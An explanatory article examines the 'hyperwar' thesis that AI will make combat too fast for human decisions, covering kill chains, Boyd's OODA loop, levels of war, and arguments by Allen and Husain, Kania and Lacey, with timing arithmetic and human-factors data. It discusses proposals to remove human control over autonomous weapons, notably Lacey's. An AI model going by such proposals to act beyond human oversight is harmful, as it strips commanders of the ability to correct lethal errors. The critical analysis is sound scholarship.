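# The hyperwar thesis: will combat become too fast for human decisions?

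## Decision cycles, levels of war and the place of the human

Supporters of the hyperwar thesis expect that armies' heavy use of artificial intelligence will shorten decision cycles so much that people must leave tactical decisions, and later operational ones, to machines. In 2017, the retired US Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain used the word "hyperwar" for conflict in which human decisions are almost absent from the decision cycle, making it nearly instantaneous. Skeptics doubt that decisions set the pace of war. They point to accidents, confusion, bad data and ammunition shortages, and they think a slower judgment is often worth waiting for.

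Nearly all of this argument relies on a few terms from military doctrine, which people on both sides use loosely. "Faster" can mean that a shell lands sooner, a staff finishes its plan sooner or a government decides sooner, and speeding up one may not speed up the others. The easiest case to start with is a single strike.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose a drone crew sees a truck that looks like a rocket launcher back into a tree line, within range of a howitzer battery. American forces would treat it as a "dynamic" target, one found too late to include in the day's plan, and would take it through six steps that soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The U.S. Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60* (2015), and the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* describe these steps in much the same way.

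*Find* is the detection step. Somebody then has to decide whether the crew has seen a target to pursue now, a target that can wait for ordinary planning, something that isn't a target, or something that nobody can classify yet. The truck starts in the last group.

To *fix* it, the staff turn more sensors on the tree line. They want a firm identification, a position accurate enough for the guns, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay put. That estimate, ten minutes in this example, sets the deadline for everything that follows. All the times in the example are invented.

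*Track* means keeping the truck in view until the strike is over. If the crew loses it behind a barn, they go back to the *fix* step, or possibly as far back as *find*.

Most of the checking happens in the *target* step. Staff officers confirm that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They check the location against the no-strike list, estimate the harm to any civilians nearby, make sure no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, pick a weapon, and get approval from whoever has the authority to give it. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because the staff have so many requirements to satisfy. They can save time by starting some of the checks during the earlier steps.

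In the *engage* step, the battery's crew must receive and understand the order before the guns fire. In the *assess* step, the drone crew looks at what is left and recommends whether to fire another volley.

All of this can happen within a few minutes. In an example from the U.S. Army, an attack helicopter crew returning from a mission spots a target, keeps watching it while the aircraft commander gets approval from higher up, shoots, and checks the result. The crew does nearly everything itself, so it has little to hand over to anyone else.

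A strike on Baghdad took longer. According to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighborhood of the city at about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003. Controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber changed course, so faster aircraft could have saved only part of the other 12. The strike did not kill Saddam Hussein, whom American soldiers captured alive that December. People can complete every step of a kill chain in good time and still be wrong about who or what is at the target.

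### Boyd's loop and the weight on orientation

A kill chain describes what one side does to one target. It leaves out what the enemy is observing and planning at the same time. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who later studied many historical campaigns, built his theory around the contest between the two sides. He described each side as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a cycle that soldiers call the OODA loop.

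The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* describes the loop in four steps. A combatant observes the surroundings, the enemy and its own forces, then orients by forming a mental picture of the situation. The commander uses that picture to make a decision and turns it into a plan that subordinates can carry out. Then the force acts. The action changes the situation, so both sides have to observe again. Because they go through the loop at the same time, a side that is consistently quicker will be on its third or fourth move while its opponent is still answering the first.

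In the tree line example, the drone video is the observation. Orientation is the battery commander's interpretation of it. The video might show a launcher about to fire, a broken-down truck, or a plywood decoy meant to make the howitzers fire and reveal their position. The commander may decide to fire, to wait, or to fire and move at once. If the guns fire, the enemy learns roughly where they are and starts a new cycle of its own.

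Boyd thought orientation the most important part of the loop. In Air University's edition of *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, his collected briefings, he described it as the store of a person's genetic heritage, cultural tradition and previous experience, and argued that it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act." Its effect on observation is the least obvious of the three. A commander who expects decoys will ask the drone crew for a thermal image of the engine, but one who has never met a decoy won't ask for the image that would show whether the target is real.

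Boyd's own drawing of the loop is also more complicated than the four-step version. In Marine Corps University's copy of *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, a late briefing, the sketch includes links for "implicit guidance and control," by which orientation steers observation and action without an explicit decision in between. A well-drilled gun crew, for example, loads without deliberating over how to do it. Boyd expected much of a force's speed to come from this implicit control, among leaders and subordinates who already shared a picture of the fight and had little need to explain themselves to one another. That shared picture would reduce their own friction (Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors, fatigue and uncertainty that make simple things difficult in war) and add to the enemy's.

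Boyd did still advocate speed. In a chart that Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces, he advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. The aim was to confuse enemies, who begin to break down when they cannot form a mental image that fits what is happening to them. Popular accounts tend to omit this aim. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations researchers, published a complaint that people often reduce Boyd's ideas to the rule that the shorter loop always wins.

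On Boyd's own terms, a faster decision cycle doesn't always give a side the advantage. *Speed versus Quickness*, published on Slightly East of New, describes an invented case in which side B cycles faster than side A, but A can follow how B is reading the situation and B can't follow A's reading. A controls the pace and so holds the initiative. B's speed might win it back, but only if A fails to press the advantage. In a 2014 piece on Slightly East of New, Chet Richards, an associate of Boyd's, describes conflict as a game of "dueling orientations," in which each side tries to keep the more accurate model of events and to spoil the other's.

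Boyd's emphasis on orientation complicates the hyperwar thesis. Its supporters cite him for the idea that the quicker side wins, and software can clearly speed up observing and acting, but whether it improves orientation depends on the software. A program that labels a truck a launcher in a tenth of a second has done the commander's orienting. If it was not trained on plywood decoys, the battery can mistake one for a real launcher sooner than it would have without the program.

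### Speed and tempo

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* defines tempo as speed over time, the consistent ability to operate quickly, and adds that only speed relative to the enemy matters. A fuller definition is the rate at which a force completes useful actions relative to its enemy. An artillery battery that fires ninety seconds after an order but then waits six hours for shells is fast but has poor tempo. A battery that needs five minutes per order but keeps firing all day may disrupt the enemy's plans far more.

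The Falklands campaign of 1982 shows how little absolute speed can matter. British troops moved slowly over bad ground in terrible weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs. But the Argentines hardly moved once they had taken up their positions, and the U.S. Marine Corps credits the British with holding the initiative throughout.

Switching from one action to the next also takes time, and how quickly a force does it can matter a lot. In the Korean War, the MiG-15 climbed and accelerated better than the American F-86 and could hold a tighter turn. But the F-86's powered hydraulic controls let its pilot switch between maneuvers sooner, and its bubble canopy let him see more. American pilots learned to force the MiGs through repeated changes of maneuver, gaining time with each change until they held a better position.

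Sometimes it is better to wait. Defenders who counterattack too early only push the attackers back, when a later counterattack might have cut them off. An ambush works only if the enemy has time to walk into it. The U.S. Marine Corps therefore counts timing as part of tempo, along with rest and resupply, because no force can operate at its peak indefinitely. A computer that halves the time between seeing a truck and shelling it increases speed, but it increases tempo only if the battery has shells to spare and the strike is worth making at that moment.

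### Three levels of war

Military doctrine divides decisions into three levels. The *tactical* level covers single engagements and battles. Whether to fire on a truck is a tactical decision, and the time available to make it ranges from seconds to perhaps a few hours.

The *operational* level concerns campaigns, which link engagements together to serve the aims of the war. Commanders at this level choose when, where and under what conditions to fight, and when to refuse battle. A commander might have to decide whether to use the coming week's shells against rocket launchers or save them for a river crossing. Such decisions usually take days or weeks. In American air operations, for example, the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, normally covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. A headquarters therefore usually works on about five orders at once, from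 one whose results it is assessing to one whose objectives it is still setting. The U.S. Air Force attributes this cycle to time and distance and to the need to have enough aircraft and crews ready, so planners who think faster can shorten only part of it.

At the *strategic* level, governments and their senior commanders decide the political aims of the war, the resources for it and the limits on force. If the launchers begin firing from across an international border, whether the howitzers may fire back is a strategic decision. Governments often take weeks or months to make such decisions, though a crisis can force them to decide within hours.

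The borders between the levels are blurry. In a nuclear war, the U.S. Marine Corps points out, deciding the direction of the war and deciding to use a weapon are nearly the same. In a peacekeeping mission, a small-unit leader's tactical action can have strategic results. Treating one level as if it were the whole war can also cause trouble. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy," striking target after target with little thought for what the strikes are meant to achieve.

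The levels of war do not have to speed up together. *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's command and control center (C2COE), assigns speed to "the sensor and the shooter" and tempo to the levels above them.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from the defense analyst Paul Scharre, whom *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) quotes at length. With a person *in the loop*, the machine does part of a task, then waits for human input. With a person *on the loop*, the machine carries out the whole task by itself while someone watches and can step in. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene.

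In the truck example, "in the loop" means that software may spot the launcher and aim the howitzers, but nothing fires until an officer approves. "On the loop" means the guns fire unless the officer stops them, and "out of the loop" means nobody can stop them in time. The same guns with the same stop button can fit either of the last two definitions, depending on how fast the engagement runs. The Marine general James Cartwright predicted in 2007 that future decision cycles would take microseconds instead of minutes, which is too short for a supervisor to press a stop button.

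Scharre's definition of being in the loop sets no minimum time for a person to decide, although the arrangement looks safer because nothing happens without that person's consent. Of the ten minutes before the launcher drives off, identifying and locating it takes four, aiming the guns and the flight of the shells take two, and checking the airspace and the no-strike list takes three. That leaves one minute for the approving officer, who ought to ask whether the truck is a decoy, whether anyone lives in the farmhouse behind it and whether it is worth the ammunition. One minute is tight, though perhaps enough. If software puts ten such trucks on the screen in the same minute, the officer has six seconds for each. Every strike would still have a human approval on record, so the officer would still be in the loop by Scharre's definition.

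The time a person takes to decide doesn't by itself show whether they exercised judgment. An officer who has watched a tree line for two days has already done most of the orienting and might decide well in ten seconds, while a newcomer could study the same picture for ten minutes and learn little. Commanders can also do some of the judging beforehand. The U.S. Air Force advises them to set priorities and acceptable risk early, so that crews and staff have guidance when a target appears. It also warns that a compressed decision cycle leaves too little time for detailed coordination, and it wants commanders to weigh risks such as friendly fire, harm to civilians, duplicate attacks and the use of whatever weapon happens to be at hand.

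Some close-range defenses against missiles and rockets already fire automatically once a crew has switched them on, because the incoming weapon would arrive before anyone could approve a shot. Few people on either side of the debate object to that, so the dispute is about how much further automation will extend, to targets such as trucks and eventually to running campaigns.

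## What the thesis claims and who has argued for it

The forecast that soldiers would lose direct control of combat is older than today's AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Thomas Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, predicted weapons so fast, small and numerous that the battlefield would become too complex for humans to direct. He thought this was not far off, because engineers were already developing the weapons and the networks to link them.

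The journalist Paul Mann summarized the argument for *Aviation Week* in *Bush Sees Long Future For Autonomous Weapons* (2001). Adams expected autonomous weapons to search for and analyze targets, help decide whether to attack, choose and release munitions, and report the results, which covers most of the kill chain. He thought the difference between a machine that helps with an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, maintained that technology could equip the warrior but not replace him.

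Adams was right on that narrow point. Software that recommends shelling a truck needs only a small change to order the shelling itself, so the officer's place in the decision depends on a rule, which the army can change. This doesn't mean the software would choose well.

Adams based the case on more than speed. A crew that can handle one fast missile may be helpless against a thousand slow drones because there are too many to look at. Sixteen years later, Allen and Husain put speed first.

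### Two destroyers

The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* published "On Hyperwar" in July 2017. The essay did not coin the word. According to the essay, "hyperwar" in the Second World War implied a global war with many theaters active at once. "On Hyperwar" keeps the idea of many things happening together and adds the near-instantaneous decision cycle. Two stories about American destroyers illustrate this meaning.

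In the first story, set on January 2, 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons attacks a destroyer. Hackers have already broken into the ship's systems undetected, corrupted its sensors and locked the crew out of its defenses. Technicians regain control of some of the ship's weapons, but the sailors can't keep up with an enemy that acts in seconds or less. Within minutes the destroyer is burning and flooding, and its wounded captain orders the crew to abandon ship.

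The second story takes place on May 28, 2027, aboard the fictional USS *Infinity*. This ship's AI cyber defense defeats the intrusion within microseconds, identifies it as the likely prelude to a physical attack and alerts the fleet. Within ten seconds the ship has called its crew to battle stations and the captain is wearing an augmented-reality headset. He checks his weapons and, with a sweep of the hand, launches the "antiswarm batteries," autonomous aircraft that fly out to meet the attackers. Some attackers still get through, destroying antennas and a gun, striking the hull at the waterline, and killing and wounding sailors. Automated damage control helps save the ship. The captain concludes that people nearly lost the ship at almost every point where they had to act or decide.

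The contrast is a poor test of decision speed because the *Infinity* has working sensors, early warning and a weapon that the first destroyer lacks. With those advantages, the first crew might have saved their ship without deciding any faster. Both stories also concern a ship under attack from incoming weapons, the case in which few people object to automatic fire. Even there, it is the captain who decides to launch, using authority he received in advance because the threat level was high. Neither story shows a headquarters handing a campaign over to a machine.

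### Four reasons to expect hyperwar

Between the two stories, Allen and Husain describe four ways in which AI would change war. The first is an unlimited supply of command. People can make only so many decisions before they tire and fall back on instinct. Software does not tire and costs little to copy, so an army could have as many decision-makers as it had computers to run them. A single officer would have to rush to assess ten trucks, while ten copies of a program could take one each. But all ten copies would have the same weaknesses, so a decoy that fooled one would fool the rest.

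The next element is concurrent action, meaning many closely coordinated attacks at once. A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger at one place for long enough and the enemy can't reinforce that place in time. To plan such an attack, people have to estimate where the enemy's reserves are and how soon they could arrive, then choose targets, routes and firing positions, and prepare alternatives. Allen and Husain expect machines to do this for a large group of sensors and weapons at once, so that a force could gather, strike and scatter, then repeat the attack elsewhere. They describe the coordination as instantaneous, though the drones would still need time to fly to the target.

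Allen and Husain also expect simpler logistics. Robots need no food or clothing, and damaged ones don't need a medical team to rescue them under fire. They write that autonomous drones will need mainly energy and ammunition, so an army could put more of its strength into fighting and less into support, although a shortage of ammunition can stop a robot force just as it can stop a human one.

The remaining change is that skill can be copied instantly. An air force that loses a drone can load the same neural network into another one, whereas losing a veteran pilot means losing years of training. It could also swap networks, turning a drone specialized in attacking air defenses into a dogfighter within moments. Allen and Husain compare this to a veteran handing a lifetime of experience to troops who have never seen battle.

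Simpler logistics and copied skill have little to do with the speed of decisions, and would make robots attractive even to a general who thought fast decisions overrated. Allen and Husain argued in a 2018 follow-up essay, which a Taiwanese military journal published in Chinese as *改變戰局的人工智慧* (2019), that autonomous systems would weaken the old link between a country's military power and how many able-bodied soldiers it has. A country short of recruits might therefore buy combat drones whatever it thought about hyperwar, so the spread of such drones is not, by itself, evidence that combat has become too fast for people.

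### What they predict at each level

Allen and Husain's boldest forecast in "On Hyperwar" is that, at the tactical level, the cycle from decision to action will shrink to fractions of a second. They expect the side whose machines can make and carry out more decisions at once to have a decisive advantage.

At the operational level, they predict that commanders will find and engage enemy formations much sooner. Machine learning would sift the intelligence, and swarms would attack the enemy's front and rear at the same time. At the strategic level, they expect a commander to draw on sensors across the theater, have petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data analyzed almost immediately, and understand the situation better than any earlier commander. They think this will let the commander act faster than the enemy can respond.

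Only the tactical forecast takes people out of the cycle. The other two still have a human commander, with better information and faster tools. But elsewhere in the essay, Allen and Husain write that machines will do the planning while humans provide "broad, high-level inputs," and that software could supply strategic decisions without limit. So the essay supports both a modest thesis, in which machines fight the engagements and people run the war, and a sweeping one, in which machines do most of both. A test in which software responds to a swarm faster than sailors do would support the modest thesis but would be very little evidence for the sweeping one.

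Husain had a commercial interest in the subject as the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board. *Proceedings* disclosed both men's roles. The essay ends by urging the United States to invest in preparing for hyperwar, which could benefit companies like SparkCognition. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the essay supports it with invented stories and forecasts, not the trial results a buyer would want.

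### The battlefield singularity

A few months later, a similar idea from China reached English-speaking readers through Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania examined Chinese-language writing on military AI and described an expected shift to "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese military's term for warfare in which AI is as central as information technology is today.

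Kania's claim about the singularity is narrower than her title. She wrote that "certain PLA thinkers" (from the People's Liberation Army, China's military) anticipated a point at which the human mind could no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders could then no longer take part in each decision, but they would keep ultimate authority from a position *on* the loop. People would still plan, administer and command while machines did most of the fighting. Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take humans out of the loop, but she added in a footnote that the PLA was unlikely to have a consensus on the issue.

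The four endnotes that support Kania's account of the singularity all cite the same article, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. China Military Online published it on March 18, 2016, under a title that Kania translates as "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game." Other Chinese officers may have agreed with Chen, but Kania cites only Chen for this idea.

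Chen's article appeared the same month that AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. According to Kania, the match led to high-level seminars in the PLA, and influential strategists took it as proof that AI could play a central part in wartime decisions. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weak support for hyperwar because Go players take turns, so a player gains nothing by moving before the opponent is ready. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, which is a reason to want a machine's advice even when there is plenty of time to consider it.

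Kania also saw reasons for the PLA to hold back. Its senior commanders tend to keep authority for themselves, and some use modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. The Communist Party also wants firm control of its army. Leaders who don't trust junior officers to make decisions may not trust AI to make them either. But Kania thought AI might appeal to these leaders as a way around poorly trained or unreliable subordinates.

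*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a broader survey for the American research organization CNA, covered 52 articles published in Chinese party, government and military outlets between October 2017 and December 2020. Of these, 34 mentioned teamwork between humans and machines. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, and some cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex. One article predicted that the roles would reverse, with humans supporting the machines' decisions.

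The writers agreed much less about decisions below the strategic level. One wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally and warned that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race." Two others would have people choose the targets and assign the missions, then leave scouting, strikes and damage assessment to the weapons. Another article limited the human role to setting goals and supplying software and data. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that these were mostly newspaper articles, which may not reflect official policy or the PLA's actual technology.

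Researchers outside the United States describe a similar division of labor. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a study from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, Iida (2020) found that PLA writers expected commanders and AI to make decisions jointly. Drones would do most of the fighting at the front, while people moved to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns. In this view, delegation stops at about the border between the tactical and operational levels.

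In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (2020), two scholars in Beijing, agree that AI speeds up Boyd's loop. They expect it to produce looser, less centralized networks of forces in battles and campaigns, but they do not think it will upset the strategic stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. In 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, stated that AI should not replace commanders. Newspaper articles make it hard to claim that China has already decided to remove people from command, though they can't show what the PLA would do if it were losing a war.

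### "Humanity's last order"

Some American advocates now go well beyond Allen and Husain. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. He assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do, and expects it to keep improving itself during the war. If AGI comes late, he thinks a version specialized for warfare will be enough, and that this version "may arrive before Christmas."

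In Lacey's scenario, software agents spend the first seconds of a war defending their own side's data and attacking the enemy's networks, while a similar battle begins in space. Millions of drones follow. Some are sent only to draw fire and report where it came from, so that the next wave can hit the enemy's most valuable systems.

A hierarchy of software agents commands the forces in this war. Suppose a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones at the first. A tactical agent can reassign some of the remaining 9,000. If the enemy destroys most of the swarm, a higher-level agent can send in drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become extreme, operational agents may bring in forces from other regions or abandon the fight there for better opportunities. Giving up the strait could settle the issue the war was fought over, so that decision might well count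 as strategic.

People would do their work before the fighting began. Lacey wants humans to decide whether to start a war, but he would let the systems defend themselves without permission if an enemy attacked first. Staff officers and AI would run thousands of simulations and write a "commander's intent," a statement of what the commander wants to achieve, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long. Once the commander gave it to the machines, humans would give no further orders. The officers would also have to write their moral limits into it, because the system would have none of its own.

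Much would then depend on one document. If something happened that the staff had not foreseen, the machines would have to interpret the text, and nobody would have time to correct a misreading. Lacey concedes that such systems may break down in situations outside their training data. He also concedes that the losing side may refuse to give up and that both sides may run out of drones and missiles first, in which case soldiers would still have to fight on the ground.

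These concessions weaken the rule that a pause for human judgment means defeat. Lacey says a force would be shattered the moment a human slowed its tempo, but he doesn't estimate how much damage a pause of a given length would do. He also calls war "always and everywhere a matter of mathematical attrition," the wearing down of an enemy through cumulative losses. If so, a side with twice as many drones might survive a delay that would ruin its opponent, and stockpile size could matter more than reacting a few microseconds faster.

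Besides Lacey, recent advocates of the thesis include Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras (2024). Ben Zweibelson suggested in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) that the battlefield might become untenable for human cognition and survival, ending some forty centuries in which people directed and fought wars.

### The thesis as five claims

The advocates disagree about dates, technology and how far up the chain of command the machines will reach, but their arguments can fit into one chain of five claims. Many of the Chinese writers accept the early claims and reject the later ones.

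1. Machines complete the decision cycle faster than people. Adams, Allen and Husain, Lacey and most of their Chinese counterparts accept this for at least some tasks. How much time an army saves depends on which steps the machines take over.

2. Human approval becomes the slowest step. If software shortens everything else, the officer's minute takes up a growing share of the total. This doesn't follow automatically from the first claim, because an army may spend longer waiting for ammunition, aircraft or a clearer picture of the target than it does waiting for the officer.

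3. The faster side wins. Lacey makes this claim in its strongest form. Breaking Defense reported a milder warning from the US Marine general Michael Groen, who described briefing commanders with charts from the day before and sending small units into dangerous places without current intelligence. American forces could usually survive such delays against the Iraqi army or the Taliban, he said, but would not against a modern, well-armed enemy. Groen's complaint was mostly about information that arrived late. An army could fix that with better software and still leave the decision to the commander.

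4. Rivalry forces delegation. Commanders who would rather keep a decision hand it to a machine because they expect the enemy to do the same. Allen and Husain warn that America's rivals are investing heavily in AI. Kania found that PLA officers feared falling a generation behind the United States and were closely studying American projects, among them Deep Green, an attempt to build software that would generate and compare options for commanders. Lacey reports that the Pentagon's research agency found that one person could control 110 drones, and that China soon announced a figure of 200. Each side can treat the other's ambitions as a reason for its own, even before anyone has shown that the systems would work in a war.

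5. Delegation spreads from tactical to operational decisions. This is the most ambitious of the five claims, and the one on which Lacey and most of the Chinese writers part company. There is a precedent for giving machines a part in very large decisions, but it didn't come about in the way the thesis predicts. Common Dreams' *robot generals* (2020) describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and all communications from Moscow had gone silent. The Soviets built it because they feared a surprise attack that would leave nobody able to give the order. They automated part of a strategic decision without first handing over the tactical and operational ones.

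## When human approval is the slowest step

The first two claims are that machines complete the decision cycle faster than people and that human approval then becomes the slowest step. Both are testable with simple arithmetic, and the results depend heavily on what else has to happen before a weapon arrives.

### Adding up a strike

The length of a strike cycle is a sum:

cycle time = sensing + communication + decision + movement + assessment

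The sum regroups the steps of the kill chain by what takes up the time. Communication is the time reports and orders spend in transit, decision is the time people take to check and approve the strike, and movement is the time the aircraft, shell or missile takes to arrive.

In a hypothetical 60-minute strike, sensing takes 12 minutes, communication 3, decision 20, movement 20 and assessment 5. If a machine made the decision instantly, the cycle would still last 40 minutes, so the force would be 1.5 times as fast. A better computer could improve on that only by shortening another step.

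Engineers calculate such limits with Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 described how much a computer gains when only part of a job runs faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the human step's share of the total time, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. In the 60-minute strike, p is one third. Doubling the speed of the human step (s = 2) makes the whole cycle 1.2 times as fast. As s grows without limit, the cycle approaches 1.5 times its original speed.

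If people need 8 seconds to respond in a 12-second engagement, p is two thirds, and removing the people makes the engagement three times as fast. Some real engagements are this short. The captain of the American destroyer USS Carney told reporters that his crew had between nine and 20 seconds in total to deal with a ballistic missile fired from Yemen (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time they had to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

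A speed-up matters only if it changes the outcome, which depends on how long the target stays within reach. In the 60-minute strike, the weapon lands after 55 minutes with human approval and after 35 without it, so waiting for approval lets the launcher escape only if it leaves between those times. In the 12-second engagement, the ship can stop a missile that gives ten seconds' warning only if it doesn't wait for approval, so the delay puts the ship itself at risk.

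### Where the minutes go in real strikes

During its 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO took an average of 14 days to approve each target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). More than a dozen nations were voting on the targets. Human decision was the slowest step because the governments had to agree with one another, which an alliance can hardly hand to software.

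General John Jumper set the US Air Force a goal of striking fleeting targets in "single-digit minutes." *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005) modeled how an American air operations center handled such targets. In the model, the staff took 8 to 29 minutes, and about 20 on average, to process a proposed target, plan the attack, approve it and release the orders.

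The aircraft then had to reach the target. Major General Daniel Leaf, who oversaw the Air Force's requirements for new capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if an airplane is 20 minutes away, no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain. With 20 minutes at headquarters and 20 in the air, eliminating all the time at headquarters would halve the total but still miss Jumper's goal.

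Most strikes were not especially urgent. Newman and colleagues cite Air Force figures showing that the 2003 invasion of Iraq included 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets. Planners nominated some 30,000 targets in that war.

The time people spend on a strike also includes a lot of clerical work. Leaf described two training flights. British Harrier pilots, following spoken directions from one landmark to the next, needed about ten minutes to find the target. American F-16 pilots with a basic data link needed less than one. The link saved that time without taking any judgment away from anyone. In the model by Newman and colleagues, a tool that let staff read exact coordinates off an image with a few clicks quadrupled the number of suitable targets the center could process. They also warned that a tool that speeds up one desk can pile up work at the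 next, which they called "moving the bottleneck."

The second claim gets stronger as armies shorten the other steps. Suppose an armed drone is already circling over the target in the 60-minute strike, so movement takes one minute instead of 20, and software cuts sensing, communication and assessment from 20 minutes to two. The cycle then lasts 23 minutes, and people account for 20 of them. Removing people would cut the cycle to three minutes, making it almost eight times as fast.

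*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. As AI speeds up the other steps, the human part of the cycle looks slower by comparison. But in the invented example, the force saved 37 minutes without rushing the officer.

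Amdahl's law, as used here, also assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they can overlap. By Benitez's figures, a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes about 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. He proposes launching some weapons early and having them transmit a request for approval in flight. If the officer takes 15 minutes to decide while the missile flies for 20, removing the officer saves no time. This approach requires a missile that the force can redirect or call off, and a radio link that still works when the officer decides.

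AI can lengthen the decision step too. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses proposals to use AI to detect nuclear missile launches faster, which is supposed to give leaders more time to think. The time from launch to impact is usually under 30 minutes. But even a very accurate system can occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, so somebody has to check, and the check may use up the minutes the software saved.

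### People react quickly and understand slowly

People can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light comes on, if that is their only task. In the 19th century, Francis Galton measured times below 190 milliseconds in young people (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015, *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*). Modern studies often report longer times, partly because their computers add delays.

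Choosing among responses takes longer. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites two large studies in which people picked one of four responses. They took an average of 556 milliseconds in a group with a mean age of 48 and 728 milliseconds in a group of 56-year-olds, though differences in equipment may explain part of the gap. Under Hick's law, choice time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from four options to eight adds about as much time as going from two to four. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that some researchers found this effect disappears with enough training.

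Reflexes therefore take less than one of the eight seconds in the 12-second engagement. The person spends the rest working out what is happening, which is harder if they have been leaving the job to a machine.

Researchers have studied this problem in cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than the rest, so a car that allows only the average time gives them too little.

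A driver taking over from an automated car can also start steering before understanding the situation on the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven. In another study, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. If those figures apply even roughly to combat, eight seconds is enough time to react reasonably but not to understand the situation fully.

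Some systems allow far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. The driver was supervising the car, but could hardly have kept it in the lane if they had waited for the signal before acting.

Drivers are an imperfect stand-in for soldiers. A driver may be writing emails when the warning comes, while a destroyer's watch team is already looking for missiles, so the team could well react faster. But unlike the driver, the team may also have to deal with an enemy trying to deceive it.

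### How much one person can supervise

The number of robots that one operator can run is called the fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drone fleets, explains that researchers estimate it from how long a robot stays usefully active on its own and how long the operator needs to deal with it. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough answer. If a drone can search alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can run about ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that found a range of eight to twelve.

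Operators can control far more vehicles if they command them in groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a field exercise at Fort Campbell for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two people took turns commanding a swarm, which on most of the main days included 80 to 90 real drones and ground vehicles and dozens of simulated ones. The commander picked a tactic, such as watching a building, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3 percent of the estimates showed overload.

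The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the communications network was failing and hardly any real vehicles were moving. The commander was struggling with the software, so fewer robots would not have helped much. The result also comes from only two people, and the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model because the commander's headset left no room for an eye tracker. Most importantly, steering a hundred robots is less demanding than judging a hundred targets.

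Ordinary practice is more cautious. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising complex operations, notes that US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In 2019, DARPA described at least one operator per aircraft as the military norm.

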